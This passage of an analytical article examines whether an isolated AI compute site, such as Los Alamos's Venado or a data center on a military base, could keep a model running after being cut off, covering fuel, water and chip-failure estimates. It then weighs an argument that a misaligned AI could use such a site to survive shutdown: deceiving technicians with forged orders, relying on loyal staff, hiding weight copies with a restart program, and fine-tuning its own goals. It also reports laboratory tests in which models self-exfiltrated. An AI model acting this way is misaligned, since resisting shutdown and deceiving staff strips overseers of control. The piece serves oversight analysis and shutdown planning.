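| Water, if evaporation removes all the heat | About 170,000 gallons | About 270 gallons |

These savings are possible only if staff can shut down the rest of the machine. A cooling pump built for several cabinets will still use more than a few percent of its normal power when most of the chips are off. With some preparation, though, a site could move a few servers to a separate room with its own generator and air-cooled radiator, which would need almost no water.

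Supercomputer centers often don't buy enough generators to run the whole machine. They provide backup power for storage, networks and some cooling so that staff can shut the machine down without losing data, and scientists restart their jobs when the power returns. Los Alamos does not appear to have said how much of Venado its backup supply could run. Commercial cloud companies usually have backup power for their entire data centers, since customers expect continuous service, but they depend on fuel deliveries in a long outage.

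The water supply also depends on electricity. Los Alamos County pumps its water from deep wells, and the laboratory treats some of its own wastewater to use in the computing center's cooling towers. Recycling reduces the demand for fresh water but doesn't recover the water that evaporates from the towers. Without power for the pumps and treatment plant, the laboratory would have to rely on stored water.

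Wildfires forced the laboratory to stop work and evacuate in 2000 and again in 2011, when staff shut down its two leading supercomputers, Cielo and Roadrunner. Smoke, blocked roads and the order to leave made the computers unavailable, even though they had not burned or lost power.

Federal officials recently approved a plan for Los Alamos that includes another supercomputing complex. Critics told Vox that the plan didn't properly account for the electricity and water it would use. More buildings would make room for more machines but also increase the load on the same power lines and wells.

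### Data centers on military bases

The government also wants private companies to build data centers on military land. In a July 2025 order on data center permits, President Trump told the Pentagon to find suitable sites and lease them. That October, the Air Force offered land on five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee, and planned to choose developers in 2026.

These are plans for large commercial data centers, and building one on a base does not make it classified or air-gapped. The base's fence and guards would make it harder for intruders to enter or crowds to block deliveries. But the operator would still buy chips, employ outside technicians and need far more power than an ordinary base uses.

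Army policy requires bases to be able to supply energy and water to critical missions for at least 14 days without outside help. A company's data center would not automatically count as a critical mission, but if it did, the base would need enough generating capacity to run it. The Army is also planning small nuclear reactors for some bases. These could run for years between refuelings, which would remove the need for daily fuel trucks, but they would need their own specialists and spare parts.

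The table shows what a cut-off site could do about each input. How long its stocks would last depends on the site's size and how much of the service its operators try to keep running.

| Input | Usual supplier | Substitute if the supply stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine operators | Cloud company or laboratory | Other cleared employees trained for the job |
| Experts for difficult faults | Cloud company, computer maker or chip maker | Manuals, local staff and possibly the AI model; some faults may remain unfixed |
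| New cleared workers | Employers, after government vetting | Workers who already have clearances |
| Software licences | Software vendors | Files loaded in advance, or software with no licence check |
| Drivers and firmware | Chip and computer makers | Stored copies of versions that work; no new firmware |
| Security patches | Software vendors | Local repairs to open-source code; known flaws stay open in the rest |
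| New model weights | AI developer | The existing model |
| Accelerators | Nvidia or AMD, through a computer maker | Spares and working chips from unused parts of the machine |
| Storage drives | Drive makers | Spares, fewer stored files and drives from unused machines |
| Pumps and network switches | Computer maker and its suppliers | Spares, adapted pumps and switches from unused cabinets |
| Electricity | Regional grid | Generators, a local power plant or a much smaller service |
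| Diesel or gas | Trucks or a pipeline | Stored fuel; solar power with batteries for a small service |
| Cooling water | Local wells, a utility or treated wastewater | Stored water, or air cooling for a few servers |

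## How long a cut-off site could keep a model running

How long a cut-off site can keep running depends mostly on how much of its equipment it powers. The same tank of diesel could power a machine of Venado's size for about nine days or a single rack of AI chips for about four months.

### Fuel and water

These estimates assume that the site loses outside power, deliveries and outside staff on the same day. It has 100,000 liters of diesel, about three and a half tanker trucks, and its generators burn 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. The generators can carry the whole load, trained staff stay on site, and nothing essential breaks. Then:

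days of power = liters of diesel ÷ (kilowatts × 24 × 0.27)

| What the site runs | Power | Diesel per day | Days on 100,000 liters | Days if cooling adds 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole machine of Venado's size | 1,662 kW | 10,800 liters | 9 | 7 |
| One rack | 130 kW | 840 liters | 119 | 91 |
| One copy of a trillion-weight model on 14 chips | 28 kW | 180 liters | 551 | Cooling already included |

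Venado's power figure comes from TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The core count in the listing matches 2,360 of Venado's 2,560 AI chips and none of its 920 CPU-only chips, so running the full machine could take more power, over 2 megawatts. But chips use less power when they are idle between questions.

Nvidia sells a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that draws roughly 130 kilowatts. At eight chips per copy, it could hold nine copies of the trillion-weight model. One rack could therefore serve a fair number of people for months on the fuel that the whole supercomputer would burn in nine days.

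The staff would have to shut down the rest of the machine quickly to get this benefit, because running all of Venado for a day would use as much diesel as running the 14-chip service for 59 days.

Water could run out before diesel. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water, more than five times the volume of diesel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Venado would evaporate about 60,000 liters a day, so it would need roughly 550,000 liters to keep running until its diesel ran out. With only 100,000 liters of stored water and no other way to cool the machine, the staff would have to shut it down in less than two days.

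The longer estimates also require the generators to keep working. Operators usually change a diesel generator's oil and filters every 250 to 500 hours. Over four months, or about 2,850 hours, the site would need supplies for six to eleven changes and a second generator to carry the load during each one. Untreated diesel also deteriorates after about a year in storage, which matters for the 551-day case.

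Solar power could replace fuel for a small enough service. With five hours of full-strength sun a day, a 28-kilowatt load needs about 135 kilowatts of panels before losses, plus batteries for nights and cloudy days. By the same arithmetic, Venado would need an 8-megawatt solar farm.

### How long the chips would last

Suppose a machine starts with N working chips, a model needs n of them, and the chips fail at a constant yearly rate r with no replacements. After t years, N × e^(−rt) chips remain on average. Setting this equal to n and solving for t gives:

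years until too few chips remain = ln(N ÷ n) ÷ r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Venado has 2,560 AI chips. If the model needs 16, slightly more than the earlier estimate of 14, and 9 percent of chips fail each year, Venado could run the model for ln(2,560 ÷ 16) ÷ 0.09 = 5.08 ÷ 0.09, or about 56 years.

The 9 percent rate is close to the one Meta saw when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Roughly half involved a GPU or its memory, which works out to about nine a year per 100 GPUs. Some of those GPUs only needed a reset, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

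*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent measurement from the same kind of work a cut-off site would do. The researchers ran language models for a year on 128 second-hand Nvidia GPUs. Eight parts failed permanently, which they count as a yearly rate of 6.25 percent. Five were CPUs, two were network cards and only one was a GPU, but the researchers had tested the GPUs beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

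Other operators report much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many repairs require the vendor. These figures cover hardware in general, so using them for chips is pessimistic. The table applies each rate to three cases.

| Yearly failure rate | Venado, 16 of 2,560 chips needed | One rack, 8 of 72 chips needed | One rack, 64 of 72 chips needed |
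| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.25% (Cao and colleagues) | 81 years | 35 years | 23 months |
| 9% (Meta's Llama 3 training) | 56 years | 24 years | 16 months |
| 24% (IBM, 2% a month) | 21 years | 9 years | 6 months |
| 60% (IBM, 5% a month) | 8 years | 4 years | 2 months |

The last column covers a model that nearly fills its rack, leaving only eight spare chips. Failures could stop the service within months or a couple of years, while a smaller model in the same rack would run for decades at the lower failure rates.

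### Why 56 years is misleading

Chips wear out, but the formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. If Venado's failure rate started at 9 percent and doubled every five years, too few chips would remain to run the model after about 16 years. The five-year doubling time is an illustration, since hardly anyone keeps AI chips long enough to measure the real one.

Chips also don't fail independently. *SSH-Net* (2026), a study of 19,319 GPUs in the retired supercomputer Titan, treats a GPU's lifetime as dependent on its location in the machine, partly because some locations are hotter. A site with failing cooling could therefore lose many chips in a short time. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use.

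The formula's biggest problem is that it ignores the shared equipment the chips need. Suppose the service depends on ten parts that have no backup, such as a pump, a switch, a power supply and the server that handles logins, and each fails at a rate of 10 percent a year. The average time until one of them fails is 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1), or one year. With one spare for each part and someone to install it, the average time until a part fails with no spare left would be about 4.7 years.

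The 10 percent rate is invented and too high for some equipment. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba found that about 0.05 percent of one type of network switch had critical errors or crashed each month, which is about 0.6 percent a year. But in Cao and colleagues' cluster, five of what appear to be 32 CPUs failed in a year, or about 16 percent. Each server had two CPUs for eight GPUs, so one failed CPU could put several healthy GPUs out of service.

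Experience with a larger machine also suggests that shared equipment fails first. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois that has some of the same Grace Hopper chips as Venado and the same type of network. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every 107 days, and staff had to restart the system after these outages. Network faults caused three, storage faults two and maintenance two. The other followed power fluctuations from a tornado. GPU errors caused none of them.

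A whole machine running on stored diesel would therefore stop when its fuel ran out, or sooner if its water tanks were small. Lack of fuel would usually stop a single rack too, although a model that needed nearly every chip could stop sooner at IBM's worst failure rate. If a small service had solar panels or the grid stayed on, the failure of a shared part would probably stop it after one to several years, depending on the site's spares and the skill of its staff. The site would run short of AI chips much later.

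### The survivable-base argument

The possibility that a site could run for months by itself underlies the argument that a misaligned AI could use one as a base to survive a shutdown. The argument has four premises:

1. A model capable of planning for its own survival is present at the site.
2. The site can keep running without the consent of anyone outside it.
3. People or machines at the site keep maintaining it.
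4. The site's network reaches something the AI can use.

If all four were true, people outside might have to cut off or attack a guarded government site to stop the AI. There seems to be no public case of an AI attempting this.

### Whether a capable model is there

Classified networks already have capable models, since Microsoft runs GPT-5.2 there and Los Alamos runs o3. It is less clear whether these models could carry out a plan that lasts for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. It also said that only certain laboratory tests had shown models persisting despite attempts to shut them down. In one test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers.

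That judgment is already partly out of date. The same report found that the length of task an AI agent can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would nearly triple by December. The July 2026 escape at OpenAI also led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an article on the office website of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California.

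Models on classified networks are usually older than the newest public ones, so they may be less capable of such an escape, but each update reduces the difference. A model capable of escaping isn't necessarily misaligned. No public evidence shows that a model on a classified network has resisted shutdown, though outsiders might never hear of it.

An AI that started elsewhere would have a harder time using the site, because it would have to get terabytes of weights through an inspected transfer or persuade someone to carry them in. The argument is more plausible for a model the government has already installed.

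### Whether the site can run without outside consent

A site with its own control plane doesn't need anyone's permission to keep running a classified model, in the narrow sense that the developer has no remote kill switch and the site can work without outside links.

A cut-off site still depends on other people's cooperation, and losing it would matter within days. A power company supplies its electricity, and drivers deliver its fuel. In a classified cloud, the staff work for Microsoft or AWS, which could tell them to stop working. A small government-owned system with its own generators comes closest to running independently, but only until the fuel runs out.

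Keeping a model running also requires the consent of the people on site, who can turn it off. Not needing outside consent therefore protects an AI only if nobody on site wants to turn it off, or if the AI can stop them from trying.

### An AI alone and an AI with helpers

An AI that controlled a site's computers but had no human help could do some maintenance. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses broken servers at Google. More than 95 percent of the parts it labels faulty are faulty, and it finds more than 95 percent of the faults. It then recommends a repair, but a technician has to carry it out. Each machine has over 100 replaceable parts, and one failed part can stop the whole machine.

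Robots can't yet replace the technician. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat loose parts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Techstrong.it reports that they need human supervision, can be slower than technicians, and have trouble with tightly packed cables. The tests are at commercial data centers, and no classified site has announced anything similar.

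Cao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how long an unattended service might last if its electricity stayed on. Their 128 GPUs had 58 incidents in a year, of which 50 needed only a reset or restart. At the same rate, 16 GPUs would have about seven incidents a year, one of which would need a new part. Software can do many of the restarts, so the service might survive for weeks or months, and with luck for more than a year. It would probably stop sooner on diesel power, because nobody would change the generators' oil.

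Some failures need a person even when nothing is permanently broken. On Delta, a GPU memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the GPU. Lablup found that repeated automatic restarts got a training job running again in only a third of cases, although manual restarts worked less often.

With people on site, the AI needs none of these abilities. Technicians would replace pumps and order filters because that is their job, and they might not know that the AI was misaligned. The AI could also deceive them with forged orders or false fault reports. A few might knowingly help it because they shared its goals, feared the consequences of stopping it, or believed it was helping their side in a war. The site could then run for as long as the fuel table shows, which could be months for a single rack.

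An AI that relies on human helpers needs them to keep cooperating. They need food and sleep, they talk to each other, and any one of them with access to the breakers can change their mind and cut the power. Deceiving a whole team for four months is harder than deceiving one person for an hour. An isolated staff might have few sources of information besides the AI, though, especially if they relied on the same network for news and orders.

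### What the network reaches

What an AI could do from the site depends more on the network than on the computers. In a sealed room, it could affect only the people inside. On JWICS, the Top Secret network, it might reach analysts and machines in many cities without crossing the air gap.

An AI there could slant an intelligence summary, leave a flaw in code it wrote for another system, or look for weakly protected computers. Each site's permissions limit these options, so a model that can only answer questions has fewer of them than an agent that can run programs and send messages. If the network operators disconnected the site, the AI could still influence the people on site but would lose its other options.

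Getting beyond the classified network would be harder still, because the diodes and guards at the boundary would block most of what the AI tried to send. The most promising route is through people, since an analyst could remember the AI's advice and repeat it outside the building. The AI would have to persuade someone to act on the advice and could not see the result directly.

### Surviving, growing and acting

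An AI that survives at a site may still be unable to grow or act outside it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which proposes a plan for responding to an AI that has escaped human control, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI depends on: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but some of them can be enough for it to survive locally. A cut-off site has a data center and temporary power, but no way to produce new chips and probably no useful robots.

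In Gruetzemacher's plan, responders first contain the AI, which means stopping it from operating freely, even if it still exists. They must then remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, or the AI will be able to operate freely again. By this standard, a disconnected site that is still running a model could count as contained, but an order to reconnect it would bring back the danger.

A model can survive without running, because its weights are files that stay intact on a drive without power. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people become less vigilant. On an isolated network such a program would have less news to monitor, but someone could still restart the model by loading a forgotten backup. To shut the model down permanently, staff therefore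 have to find and erase every copy as well as turn off the power.

Expanding a cut-off site's AI capacity would be much harder than keeping its existing models running. Venado has room for about 180 copies of a trillion-weight model, each able to handle several conversations at once, but it couldn't hold more without more chips. Training a new model on the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 would take the whole machine about 14 months, and nine days of fuel would be enough for about 2 percent of the work.

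The AI could still modify itself if it had the training software and permission to use it. Fine-tuning could make the model better at particular tasks or change its goals. Fully fine-tuning a trillion-weight model would take about 223 of Venado's chips, which would draw roughly 157 kilowatts, based on the power per chip implied by TOP500's listing. At that rate, the 100,000 liters of diesel would last about 98 days.

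### The best arguments on each side

AI safety writers disagree about how much an AI would depend on people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants that supply it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND argues that AI could not easily cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, the RAND report behind his article lists four things an AI would need to do so, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

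Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate over when AI could become self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines this as having the factories, mines and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labor, and thinks it is likely within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks it could take 50 years or more and points to slow progress in robotics. On either forecast, an AI alone at a military site in 2026 could not maintain itself for long.

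The survivable-base argument can work without self-sufficiency, however, because it doesn't require everyone to be dead. An AI could let people keep the power plants running while it waited for better robots. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* says that an AI would have no reason to hurry once humans had permanently lost control. But this assumes that humans have already lost control, which is the hardest step. Four months of fuel would help an AI only if the people outside couldn't stop it in that time.

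A better reason to take the argument seriously is that people may choose to protect the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep its legal authority over an AI and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to switch off because there is no workable replacement. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, even after calling its developer a security risk. In a war, commanders might keep a suspicious model running because their forces relied on it, and the site's guards would protect it from anyone who disagreed, so the AI would not need robots or a secret plan to control the site.

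A site with one loyal team might also give an AI time to gain influence elsewhere. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could become dangerous if there were enough of them with enough resources. One site has far too few chips to run that many AIs, but a site connected to the rest of a military could help an AI persuade people to give it more chips.

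The main objection is that a military base is a poor hiding place. The government knows where it is and how much power it normally uses, and the computers can't move. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI confined to data centers is fairly straightforward, but that finding rogue copies that have spread could be effectively impossible. An AI that could get out would probably do better to rent computers under false names or spread across thousands of poorly secured ones. Gruetzemacher likewise puts measures against a single data center in the mildest of his three classes of response.

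The argument is therefore weak for an AI acting alone. It would have to maintain equipment it can't touch, at a location its opponents know, while relying on a network they can cut. The argument is stronger if people on site obey or depend on the AI and officials outside disagree about whether to stop it. Even then, stored fuel would keep the site running for months at most, and the AI's influence would depend on its connections staying open.

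### Who could stop the service

Several groups could stop the model or limit what it does, but only some could do so directly. Their exact powers differ between sites, and the table assumes that staff cooperate unless otherwise noted.

| Who | What they could do | What would happen to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrators on site | Stop the serving software and erase the weights | It stops in seconds; erasing every copy takes longer |
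| Building technicians | Open the breakers or turn off the cooling | It stops at once, or within minutes as the chips overheat |
| Network operators | Disconnect the site from the classified network | It keeps running, but only people on site can use it |
| The official who accredited the system | Withdraw its authority to operate | It keeps running until staff carry out the decision |
| Power company and fuel suppliers | Cut the power lines and stop deliveries | It runs on stored fuel for days or months |
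| AI developer | Warn the agency and refuse further updates | It keeps running |
| Military commanders | Order the staff to shut it down, or send in troops if they refuse | It stops when someone reaches the equipment |

In July 2026, Lieu and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let US officials order AI companies to shut down models that endangered human life or the economy. But the company that made a model may be unable to shut it down on a classified network, so the order would have to go to the agency or cloud company that runs the machines.

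Emergency shutdown equipment also raises a conflict between safety and endurance. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that disconnect an AI if the breakers themselves malfunction, but the armed forces usually want a wartime system to keep running when communications fail or an attack damages its controls. A site could partly satisfy both aims by giving its staff a hand-operated breaker that no software can override. It would work without any outside connection, but someone on site would have to be willing to use it.
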